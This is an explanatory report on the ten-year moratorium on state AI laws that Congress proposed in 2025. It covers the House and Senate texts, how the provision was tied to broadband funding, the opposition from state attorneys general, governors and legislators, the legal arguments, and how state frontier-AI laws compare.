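# How state attorneys general, governors and legislators opposed the federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025

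## What would the moratorium have stopped states from doing?

In May and June 2025 the United States Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state laws that regulate artificial intelligence (AI). House Republicans put it into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill mostly about taxes and spending. State officials from both parties wrote to Congress opposing it, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

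Congress had not passed a broad AI law, and states were writing their own. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide from the free-market R Street Institute, Frazier and Thierer (2025) put the number of AI bills in the first five months of 2025 at more than 1,000, the great majority of them in state legislatures. Both sides made it sound easier than it was to determine how many of the resulting laws the moratorium would have covered. The House wrote a ban with exceptions that lawyers interpreted in incompatible ways. The Senate then made the ban a condition on federal broadband money, and senators could not agree on how much money was at stake.

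### Preemption, reconciliation and the Byrd Rule

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law can preempt, or displace, state law. A valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also state explicitly in a statute that it displaces state law. The moratorium took the second approach, called express preemption. When a statute's wording is ambiguous, courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety, though lawyers dispute how far that presumption applies to express preemption.

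Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, the minority's power to hold up a vote by prolonging debate. A reconciliation bill, which uses a budget procedure dating from 1974, needs only a simple majority. In *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2025) thought the moratorium had almost no chance as ordinary legislation, which would explain why its supporters put it in a budget bill.

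The Byrd Rule limits this shortcut to budget matters. Each provision must change federal spending or revenue, and the change must not be "merely incidental" to some other aim. Any senator can object to a provision that fails this test, and keeping it then takes 60 votes. In practice, the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, hears both parties beforehand, and the majority normally removes whatever she advises against. A provision with no budget effect of its own can stay if it is a necessary term or condition of one that spends or raises money. In June, the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium to fit this exception.

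### The House text and its exceptions

The first draft, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025), carries the date 11 May. The committee approved it on 14 May, and on 22 May the House passed a revised version by 215 votes to 214, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported. (IAPP is a professional association for privacy specialists.)

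AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) archives the wording that passed. Under section 43201(c), "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce", for ten years from enactment, any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". The ban applied to enforcement, so a state could still have passed AI laws and kept them on the books, but it could not have fined or sued anyone under them. The provision did not settle whether, once the ten years ended, a state could pursue breaches committed during them.

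The definitions were broad. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that ran on AI "in whole or in part". An automated decision system was any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that produced a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". The second definition covered many things that few people would call AI, such as an insurer's statistical model for pricing policies.

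The moratorium had four exceptions. One was for laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to make AI easier to use, either by removing legal obstacles or by streamlining procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement. A law that made it easier to test AI in some industry would have qualified.

The exception that mattered most to supporters covered generally applicable laws, which treat AI like any other technology or conduct. The bill allowed a "substantive design, performance, data-handling, documentation, civil liability, taxation, fee, or other requirement" on AI only if federal law imposed it, or if a generally applicable law imposed it "in the same manner" on non-AI systems that "provide comparable functions".

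A separate clause required fees and bonds to be "reasonable and cost-based" and to treat AI like comparable systems. A state could therefore recover the cost of processing a permit but could not impose a levy on AI companies alone. Finally, the bill exempted any provision of state law "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty".

The bill put "or" before the exception for criminal laws, but it joined the clauses on AI-friendly laws, general laws and fees with "and". Under a literal reading, a non-criminal law would have had to satisfy all of these clauses to be exempt. A general consumer-protection statute would have failed, because its main purpose is not to promote AI. Frazier and Thierer instead treat each clause as a separate exemption. Weil wrote that neither the committee's text nor the House's appears to support the claim that generally applicable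 laws were exempt.

The drafting history supports both readings. The committee's draft used "and" even between removing legal obstacles and streamlining procedures. Read literally, that required a law to have both as its primary purpose, which is absurd enough to suggest the drafters meant a list of alternatives. But the revised bill changed this "and" to "or" and left the later ones alone, so a company's lawyer could have argued that the House meant those literally. Although a court would probably have preferred the list of alternatives, because the literal reading leaves the clause about general laws with almost no effect, the parties could still have litigated the point in every case.

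### Four state laws under the House text

Utah requires businesses to disclose when a consumer is dealing with generative AI, and makes those that fail to disclose it properly liable for AI that breaks consumer-protection law, according to *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, a memo by Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. The moratorium would have blocked the disclosure duty because it applies only to AI, no federal law imposes it, and its purpose is to inform consumers, not to speed AI into use. Utah might have replied that the duty binds the business and not the system, but the phrase "otherwise regulating" in the moratorium is broad enough to make that a weak defence. This is the easiest of the four cases, and the same reasoning applies to most laws written specifically for AI, including Colorado's, which MultiState's *Congressional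 AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* lists among those the moratorium would block.

The civil part of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law that protects people against unauthorised use of their voice or likeness, is much harder to classify. According to Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, the act bars reproducing an artist's voice by any technological means, but Tennessee obviously passed it because AI had become good at copying voices. Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, found no case law that settles whether such a law counts as generally applicable. On its face, the act imposes the same duty on someone who imitates a singer with ordinary editing software as on someone who uses AI, which favours Tennessee. But Arnold and Bullock (2025) write in *The AI Moratorium* that laws of this type "almost exclusively target AI systems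 and outputs". They were discussing a later Senate draft, where the test was whether a law placed a disproportionate burden on AI. The act had a better chance under the House text, which required only that the requirement apply "in the same manner". The civil part might therefore have survived, but Tennessee could not have counted on it.

The moratorium's wording clearly would have allowed criminal bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The committee's draft had no criminal exception and would have blocked a ban written specifically for AI images. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the exception was added after talks with consumer-protection groups and was important for enforcement against this material. The effect on the civil side of such laws is uncertain. If a statute lets a prosecutor charge an offender and also lets the victim sue over the same act, the words "to the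 extent" could preserve only the prosecution or the whole provision.

That leaves ordinary deceptive-practices statutes, which forbid businesses to mislead their customers. State attorneys general enforce them mostly through civil suits. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who backed the moratorium, said at a hearing that states would be free to use such statutes provided they did not target AI. He was probably right. A court could hold that a statute that never mentions AI does not "regulate" it and so needs no exception, or that it does regulate AI but qualifies for the exception as a general law.

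Opponents attacked the second of these routes through the phrase "comparable functions". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned memo against the committee's draft, pointed out that AI mostly replaces people, not older machines. A chatbot that sells insurance does the job of a human agent, so there may be no non-AI "system" on which the law imposes the same duty. The memo concluded that a self-driving car could ignore state speed limits. Few judges would have accepted that, particularly if they applied the presumption against preemption. But the wording did leave a gap, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, made a more modest version of the objection. In The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025), she accepted that the exceptions could reasonably be read to save general privacy laws, but warned that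 states "can't count on" courts to agree when the moratorium was so plainly meant to restrain the states.

### How the Senate turned a ban into a funding condition

The House had tried to tie its ban to the budget by appropriating, in the same section, $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernise its own computer systems with AI. Weil thought this had no chance of satisfying the Byrd Rule, because the department could buy software without a decade-long suspension of state law. He pointed to 2021, when the parliamentarian advised against a minimum-wage increase even though official estimates showed substantial effects on the budget. State AI laws had a much weaker connection to the federal budget.

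Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore attached the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund that gives states money to extend internet access. On 5 June the committee released a text that added $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure. The text made a state's eligibility depend on pausing its AI rules, according to Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025). A grant recipient's promise is a far more natural "term or condition" of spending than a ban on states that receive nothing. The change also gave states a choice, at least on paper, since a state that declined the money could keep enforcing its laws. For states that accepted, the Senate version reached further than the House bill in one respect, because it had no exception for criminal liability,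 according to the *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, judged that the prohibition in the first Senate draft was still a standalone measure, much like the House's, and so was unlikely to pass the Byrd Rule. Cruz's staff tied the prohibition more closely to the funding and renamed it a "temporary pause". On Saturday 21 June the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared the provision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025).

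The argument then shifted to which federal money depended on the moratorium. Cruz published the revised text on 25 June and insisted that the pause was voluntary. A state would have to observe it "if and only if" it chose to take part of the new $500 million, according to a committee statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*. Cantwell replied that the text put all $42.45 billion of BEAD money at risk, and gave Utah as an example. The federal government had already committed $317 million of that money to Utah, but the state had not yet committed it to the companies that would lay the cables. On her reading, Utah could not pass the money on until it certified that it would stop enforcing its AI laws, even if it wanted none of the new funds. The Commerce Department could also withdraw the $317 million and reissue it with the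 moratorium attached.

Bullock and Arnold's (2025) analysis of the BEAD question, *The AI Moratorium*, partly supports each senator. They read the funding freeze as covering only money made available after the bill became law, which contradicts Cantwell's claim that existing grants would stop at once. But a separate clause let the department withdraw "grant funds" from any state out of compliance, and nothing limited this to the new money. A state that took a share of the $500 million and later broke the moratorium, even by accident, could lose its entire BEAD grant. If the new money had been divided in the same proportions as the old, Utah would have gained about $3.7 million and put $317 million at risk. Even a state that refused the new money faced some risk, because the department could withdraw its grant for another reason, such as poor performance, and attach the moratorium when it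 paid the money out again. Cruz was right that states could choose whether to join the programme, but calling it optional was misleading about how much they could lose.

MacDonough, the Senate parliamentarian, had doubts too. She met Cruz and Cantwell on the evening of 25 June, and Cantwell told reporters the next day that MacDonough had asked for a rewrite, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in ‘big, beautiful bill’*. She may have missed another flaw. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a memo of 26 June, argued that private companies could probably enforce the pause themselves. In 1992 the Supreme Court had allowed airlines to do so under a similarly worded statute. An AI company sued by a state could then have asked a judge to dismiss the case, whatever the Commerce Department thought. It is hard to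 see how giving this right to companies that are not party to the grant can be a necessary condition of paying it.

Senate parliamentarian MacDonough ruled on Friday 27 June that the provision could stay in the bill if its conditions applied only to the added $500 million, according to Senate Democrats' account of her decision, quoted in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). The text now had to say that the older $42 billion was not tied to the pause. The moratorium could go to the Senate floor without needing 60 votes, but a simple majority could also remove it. If every Democrat voted to remove it, they would need four Republicans to join them.

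## Which state officials opposed it, and how did they organise?

State officials began writing to Congress within days of the House committee's draft. Associations that lobby for state governments wrote first, and attorneys general and individual legislators soon followed. Republican governors, who risked annoying a president of their own party by criticising his main bill, waited until the last week of June.

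### The letters to the House

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the bipartisan body that represents state legislatures in Washington, wrote to the House Energy and Commerce Committee to oppose the provision. It announced the letter on 14 May, the day the committee approved the draft, in *NCSL Opposes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Legislation* (2025).

NCSL could move this fast because it already had a policy on AI. Its members had unanimously approved a resolution at their August 2024 summit (Tabin, 2025, *Testimony on Behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures*). MultiState's *AI Takes Center Stage at State Legislative Gatherings* explains that NCSL uses such resolutions to set out what state legislatures want from the federal government, not to offer bills for members to introduce in their own states.

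The 2024 resolution urged Congress to consult the states when drafting AI laws and to consider the effect on state law. It came nine months before the House provision, so NCSL's members had not voted on this moratorium, and its staff and officers applied a general policy to a particular bill. That seems fair, since banning states from enforcing their laws is nearly the opposite of consulting them, but it is weaker than a vote by the members against the moratorium itself. The National Conference of State Legislatures' *Tech and Comms Committee policy book* (2026) explicitly opposes "any attempt" by Congress, federal agencies or the administration to preempt state laws on AI.

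On 16 May, 40 attorneys general (AGs) wrote to the majority and minority leaders in Congress, asking them to reject the moratorium. StateScoop described the letter as coming from the National Association of Attorneys General, their professional body. Two Republicans, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and John Formella of New Hampshire, led the effort with two Democrats, Phil Weiser of Colorado and Charity Clark of Vermont, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's Office (*TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment*, 2025).

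Other officials wrote in the same week. NASAA (2025), the association of state securities regulators, sent its objections on 16 May. On 20 May a bipartisan group of Members of the California Legislature (2025) wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. The same day James, Campbell and colleagues (2025), who led two committees of the Vermont House, wrote to their state's three members of Congress, two Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with them. The letter probably changed no votes, because all three were already unlikely to support the bill. The next day Tabin, who lobbies Congress for NCSL, testified to one of the two Vermont committees and listed the organisations that had already objected. The House still passed the provision on 22 May.

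### The letters to the Senate

In a letter on 3 June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states asked Congress to reject any provision in that year's reconciliation bill that preempted state or local AI laws. The lead signatories were Brandon Guffey, a Republican who chairs a panel on AI regulation in the South Carolina House, and Liz Larson, the Democratic minority leader of the South Dakota Senate. The signatories were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. They made up fewer than 4% of the roughly 7,400 state legislators in the United States, so the letter does not show that most legislators opposed preemption.

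The request was also fairly narrow. It concerned "this year's reconciliation package", so a legislator who eventually wanted a national AI law could still sign it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), one of the groups behind the letter, said there was room to debate preempting a targeted set of state laws if Congress also passed a federal framework.

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) wrote to the Senate on 5 June, the day the Commerce Committee released the text that tied the moratorium to broadband money. On 24 June its Executive Committee and its president, Wayne Harper, the Republican president pro tempore of the Utah Senate, urged all senators to reject the provision. They also objected to the funding condition and asked Congress to work directly with state leaders "without coercion or federal overreach" (NCSL, *NCSL Urges Senate to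 Oppose AI Moratorium*, 2025). State insurance regulators, through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, wrote to the Senate's two party leaders and to Cruz and Cantwell.

The campaign was busiest on Thursday 26 June, the day after Cruz published his revised text. Six associations of state and local government sent a joint letter to the leaders of both parties in both chambers (NASCIO, 2025). NASCIO, which represents state chief information officers, signed it with the Council of State Governments, the National Association of Counties, the National League of Cities, the United States Conference of Mayors and the International City/County Management Association. They asked for more than the legislators had, wanting Congress to remove the moratorium, refuse to attach it to any federal funds and oppose all future attempts to preempt state and local AI policy.

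ARI held a virtual press conference the same day with eight state legislators from Utah, Tennessee, Wisconsin, Montana, Ohio and South Carolina, according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. All eight were Republicans, which made sense because the votes still in doubt were Republican. Guffey told reporters that if the moratorium passed, his first plan was to pass AI regulations "just to challenge it in court".

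Also on 26 June, *The Washington Post* published *America Can’t Wait 10 Years to Regulate AI* by Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas and a former press secretary to President Trump. Sanders praised the budget bill but asked senators to join Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, two Republicans who were already fighting the moratorium. In an interview with Adams (2025), *Sarah Sanders Joins Conservative Critics of AI Provision in GOP Budget Bill*, she also said that states could not wait ten years to ban abusive content.

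The next day Republican governors (2025) from 17 states wrote to Johnson and to John Thune, the Senate majority leader, asking them to remove the provision before the bill reached Trump's desk. Sanders led the group, according to the Arkansas Governor's Office's *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*. She or her staff very probably drafted the letter, since much of it matches her article almost word for word and its first examples are Arkansas's laws. The governors left out her appeal to follow Hawley and Blackburn, which would have been awkward in a letter to the leader both senators were defying. They also left out her warning that Arkansas could not ban AI child pornography for a decade.

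Their letter carries the same date as the parliamentarian's ruling, which left opponents dependent on Republican votes.

### How many states signed?

Forty attorneys general signed the letter, representing 37 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands. This is why Insurance Journal (2025) and many others reported 40 state attorneys general, while *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, from Senator Blackburn's office, gives 37.

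Fifteen of the 37 were Republicans: the AGs of Arkansas, Indiana, Kansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Hampshire, North Dakota, Ohio, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, South Dakota, Tennessee, Utah and Virginia. The other 22 were Democrats, and they included every Democratic state AG then in office. The letter was therefore bipartisan, but the 13 state AGs who did not sign it were all Republicans.

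The governors' letter had 17 signatories, a majority of the country's Republican governors (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Nine of them governed states whose AG had not signed in May, and they represented most of those states.

| Who signed | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| AG and governor | 8 | Arkansas, Louisiana, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Carolina, South Dakota, Tennessee, Utah |
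| AG only | 29 | Northeast: Connecticut, Maine, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, New Jersey, New York, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont; Midwest: Illinois, Indiana, Kansas, Michigan, Minnesota, Ohio, Wisconsin; South: Delaware, Maryland, Mississippi, North Carolina, Virginia; West: Arizona, California, Colorado, Hawaii, Nevada, New Mexico, Oregon, Washington |
| Governor only | 9 | Alabama, Alaska, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, Wyoming |
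| Neither | 4 | Florida, Kentucky, Texas, West Virginia |

Across the two letters, the attorney general, the governor or both signed in 46 states. Where only one signed, the count doesn't show whether the other agreed. Democratic governors had no chance to sign the Republican governors' letter, so the "AG only" row understates opposition among governors.

The Republican governors and AGs of South Dakota and Louisiana, the home states of Thune and Johnson, had all signed. The two men who controlled the bill's path through Congress were therefore hearing objections from the most senior officials of their own party at home.

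### The four missing states

Two of the missing states were home to the moratorium's main sponsors. Cruz represents Texas, and Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee that wrote the provision, represents a Kentucky district. Republican officials there may have been reluctant to oppose a colleague in public, though none gave that as a reason. Kentucky's governor, Andy Beshear, is a Democrat, so only its AG could have put the state on either list.

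Guthrie defended the provision as a step towards one national standard (James, 2025, *Kentucky is among the states stepping into AI regulation*). Kentucky had just passed a law on the state government's own use of AI. State technology officials said they did not yet know how federal action might affect it (James, 2025, *Kentucky AI work continues, despite uncertainty stemming from federal spending bill*).

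Texas had more open dissent. Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a broad AI law, which would probably have put the state's share of the new federal money at risk, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican in the Texas House, joined legislators from Virginia and Utah in opposing the moratorium on 3 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers Oppose Ban on State AI Laws* (2025). Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, called the moratorium "federal overreach" and wrote to Cruz and to John Cornyn, the other Texas senator, on 30 June, asking them to remove it. Her husband, the Texas AG Ken Paxton, was running against Cornyn in the Republican primary, as The Dallas Express (2025) pointed out, but that is a poor explanation for her position because he had not signed the AGs' letter and she had state laws of her own to defend.

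Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, opposed the moratorium but did not sign Sanders's letter. Green reports in *DeSantis opposes proposed AI restrictions in new Senate bill* that, while the Senate was considering the provision, he told a press conference it would hinder states' ability to regulate AI. He later accepted part of the case for preemption, saying that he did not want "woke" AI rules from California either, but "that's not a reason to take away Florida's rights", according to Orlando Weekly.

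That leaves West Virginia, whose Republican AG, John McCuskey, supported the moratorium outright. He called it "smart" and said it would help the United States keep its lead over China and Russia, according to 99.7 WTN's *W.Va. AG McCuskey to Newsmax*. He also had a local reason, since he expected energy-producing states to burn coal and gas to supply the large amount of electricity AI would need. But at least one West Virginia legislator must have signed the letter of 3 June, since its signatories came from every state.

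### Who did the organising?

Advocacy groups assembled the legislators' letter. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, an article from the Transparency Coalition, credits the coalition itself, ARI, Encode, Common Sense and Mothers Against Media Addiction, all of which work on the harms or governance of digital technology. Pluribus News reports that ARI coordinated the effort. The almost exactly even party split among signatories is probably due in part to deliberate recruitment.

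The groups may also have written much of the text. ARI helped write 203 legislators' letter opposing another preemption proposal in 2026, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, from Senator Mike Moore's office. If ARI did the same in 2025, we can learn little from the wording about how each of the 260 would have made the argument.

The advocacy groups gave legislators a text, a date and some publicity, but they did not necessarily create the opposition, because legislators already had their own network. By 13 May, before the House committee had voted, a multistate group of legislators who work on AI was looking for Republicans to oppose the moratorium, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). It started with those who had signed its open letter the previous December, including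 Capriglione and Republicans from Kentucky, Alaska and Montana. Guffey had already campaigned for the Take It Down Act, a federal law against non-consensual intimate images, and Larson had introduced bills on deepfakes.

Judging by their own announcements, the AGs and governors depended less on outside help. Skrmetti's office named four AGs as leaders, Sanders's office named Sanders, and neither office credited an advocacy group. NCSL answered to its members, whose resolution supported its position. The moratorium's supporters were organising too. The Texas Tribune reported that the American Innovators Network, a pro-technology group, lobbied Senate offices and used targeted emails, calls and texts.

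A better reason for caution about the letters is that nearly everyone who signed them stood to lose power. Attorneys general had an obvious interest in keeping the right to bring cases, and legislators in keeping the right to legislate. They didn't need advocacy groups to persuade them to object, so their opposition was probably sincere. But they would have had much the same reason to object if a single national rule had been the better policy, so the number of signatures doesn't show whether they were right.

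## What did they argue, and do the arguments hold?

State officials argued that the moratorium would remove consumer protections without replacing them, and that states should be free to write their own AI laws. They were mostly right about consumer protection, though some exaggerated the range of laws they would lose. Their argument for state control was strong for laws about how people use AI and much weaker for laws about how companies build it. By late 2026, many state officials were making a similar distinction.

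### The consumer-protection case

The 40 attorneys general warned that the moratorium would be "wholly destructive" of states' efforts (quoted in a law firm's note, *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*, 2025). Their examples included laws against deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or audio), limits on rent-setting algorithms, bans on spam calls, and requirements to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

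Senators Maria Cantwell and Marsha Blackburn gave more examples at Cantwell's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025), held on 18 June with the AGs of Tennessee and Washington. San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis had banned the use of AI to set rents. Seventeen states had privacy laws that let people opt out of profiling by AI systems. Washington State had a law against deepfakes of political candidates.

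The moratorium threatened some of these laws more than others. Most bans on spam calls apply however the caller produces the voice, so they would probably have survived as generally applicable laws. The law firm took the same view of general privacy laws in its note. But the opt-outs in those laws apply only to automated profiling, which is very close to the House bill's definition of an automated decision system. A state could therefore have lost the opt-out but kept the rest of its privacy law.

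Congress offered no substitute for most of these laws. The main exception was the Take It Down Act on intimate images, which Trump had signed in May 2025. Supporters of the moratorium replied that a pause would give Congress time to write national rules. Congress has been slow even without a pause. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September 2026 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. A moratorium might well have slowed Congress further, because it would have given AI companies the relief from state law that they now have to bargain for.

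Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, told the press conference that governments had taken too long to deal with social media's harms to children. This is a good argument for acting early, but not obviously for leaving the job to states, which were slow too. Section 230 is a closer parallel to the moratorium. This 1996 federal law shields websites from most liability for what their users post, including under state law, and Congress has significantly narrowed it only once, in 2018. A ten-year moratorium could have been just as hard to undo.

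### Why attorneys general feared for ordinary cases

Skrmetti also worried about cases that have little to do with AI laws. He named Agri Stats, a data company that he said had helped meat and poultry producers fix prices, and RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. He said both involved collusion through AI. He accepted that traditional laws "clearly encompass this behavior" and that states would have an argument under the moratorium's exception, but he feared that technology companies would argue the opposite whenever a product had an AI component.

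These examples were not ideal because Tennessee had joined the US Justice Department in suing both companies under federal antitrust law, and a moratorium on state laws would not have affected those claims. The worry makes more sense for claims under a state's own consumer-protection statute, where even a weak preemption defence can add a motion to dismiss and an appeal. An AG with a small budget might settle for little or not sue at all. States would probably have won most of these disputes, but only after spending time and money on them.

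The AGs may also face defendants who can afford to fight them in court. In September 2026, 26 of them told Congress they were working to hold the leading AI companies accountable "under existing state laws", according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026).

### What the governors got wrong

The 17 Republican governors were less careful than Skrmetti. In their letter of 27 June, they cited Arkansas's laws on copyright in generative AI, on the use of a person's likeness and on sexually explicit AI images of real people, as well as Utah's disclosure law. They claimed the provision would prevent such protections from taking effect for ten years.

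That fairly describes how the House text would have affected Utah's disclosure duty. But the text exempted criminal laws, so Arkansas could still have prosecuted people under any criminal ban on explicit images. And a rule about who owns an AI-generated picture arguably doesn't regulate AI systems.

The House text was also out of date by then. The Senate version had no criminal exception, which made the concern about explicit images more reasonable, but a state could avoid the moratorium by refusing broadband money. The governors wrote that Congress would "strip the right of any state to regulate this technology in any way", which was wrong under either text. They could have argued, as Cantwell did, that refusing the money was too expensive.

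### States as laboratories

The governors asked Congress to let states act as "laboratories of democracy", and Nick Brown, Washington's Democratic attorney general, used the same phrase. It goes back to a 1932 dissent by Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote that a state could try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. If Utah's disclosure rule annoys customers and doesn't help anyone, other states can decline to copy it.

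States had also acted much faster than Congress. Cantwell counted 24 states that had enacted some AI law in 2024, while the bills she and Blackburn had worked on in the Commerce Committee had failed to pass.

But Brandeis's laboratory argument was for state experiments that don't put the rest of the country at risk. A rule about how Philadelphia landlords may use pricing software affects mainly Philadelphia. A rule about how a company must train or test a model affects everyone who uses the model, because the company is unlikely to build a separate one for each state. The argument is therefore much stronger for the first kind of rule, which covers most of the laws that officials cited in 2025.

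The governors also objected that Congress was "burying" the provision in a large bill "without a thoughtful public debate". This was true, since the House passed the moratorium within two weeks of the first draft. But the objection is to how Congress pursued preemption in 2025, and it hardly applies to a bill that its sponsors publish for comment.

### Did Congress have the power?

NCSL called the moratorium an infringement of state authority, which could mean that Congress had no power to enact it or only that it would be wrong to do so. Brown accepted that the federal government can preempt state AI regulation, but said it "really shouldn't do that when there's no other protections at the federal level".

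He was very probably right that Congress has this power. The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, and the Supreme Court reads this broadly. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), it allowed Congress to ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because of the combined effect on the national market. Regulating AI products that companies sell in all 50 states is far easier to justify under the same clause.

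States had a better argument under the anti-commandeering doctrine, which stops Congress from giving orders to state governments. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting. The House moratorium was similar in form, since it barred states from enforcing certain AI laws.

Under *Murphy*, however, a preemption law must rest on one of Congress's own powers and must regulate private parties in substance, whatever its wording. The Court's example of a valid law was the airline deregulation statute, which is worded as a restraint on states but in effect gives airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules. The moratorium would have given AI companies a comparable right. States could have replied that airlines still had federal rules to follow, whereas Congress was offering none for AI. That might have persuaded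 some judges, but Congress has barred states from taxing internet access since 1998 without imposing a federal tax instead.

The Senate version raised a different question because it tied the moratorium to BEAD broadband funding. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. It required such conditions to be clear, to relate to the purpose of the funding and to stop short of compulsion. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it found compulsion where states stood to lose all their Medicaid money, which was more than 10% of an average state's budget. The entire BEAD program equals only about 1.4% of the roughly $3 trillion states spend each year.

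Compulsion would therefore have been hard to prove. The argument that the condition was unclear was more promising, since Cruz and Cantwell could not agree on which money it covered, but the parliamentarian's ruling of 27 June required the Senate to fix much of that ambiguity. NCSL's claim is much stronger as a policy argument than as a constitutional one.

### The case for a single national rule

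The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and well over 100 other business associations wrote to the Senate on 9 June to support the moratorium. They pointed to more than 1,000 AI bills that year and warned that small businesses could not cope with conflicting rules. The National Venture Capital Association (2025), which represents investors in startups, added that legal uncertainty would drive money and talent abroad while China advanced.

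The evidence was thin. Most bills never become law, so a count of 1,000 bills is a poor measure of the rules companies must follow. The Chamber cited its own finding that 25% of small-business owners avoided AI tools over "legal or compliance issues". That figure comes from a September 2024 report, published when few state AI laws were in force, and the owners could equally have been worried about copyright or federal privacy rules. Neither letter included an estimate of how much state laws had slowed any American company relative to a Chinese one, and the governors didn't offer one either. They agreed that competition with China mattered but refused to trade safety for it.

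The business groups had a much better argument about spillover. As the Chamber pointed out, states that pass no AI laws still get products built to satisfy the states that do. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) adds that a few states could set national standards in practice, which "undermines democratic accountability". South Dakotans, for example, cannot vote for the California legislators whose laws could shape the products they use.

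On 23 June 2025, six Democratic AGs, including California's, called the patchwork concern overstated because states work together and build on one another's laws, according to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild. This is a fair answer on compliance costs, but the spillover problem would get worse if states reached uniformity by copying California, because California would then have even more influence over the others.

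Some state officials were open to a national law, including Attorney General Phil Weiser, who helped lead the AGs' May letter. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, he quoted his 2019 view that a comprehensive federal privacy law would be the "first best solution", provided state AGs could enforce it.

### How different are the state laws?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all regulate companies that develop frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them with one another and with the draft Great American AI Act, a federal proposal from June 2026. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They differ mainly in reporting, penalties and audits.

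| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes | Yes, every six months |
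| Ownership and business filings with a state agency | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A company can comply with all three state laws by following the strictest rule on each point. It would report incidents within 72 hours (or 24 in California if lives are in immediate danger), hire an auditor and file some extra paperwork. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the burden on them is small, so the arguments about a patchwork of laws and about startups are both weak here.

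The similarity is partly deliberate, because the lead sponsors of the three laws evidently coordinate. Senator Gounardes' *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* is a joint statement by those sponsors.

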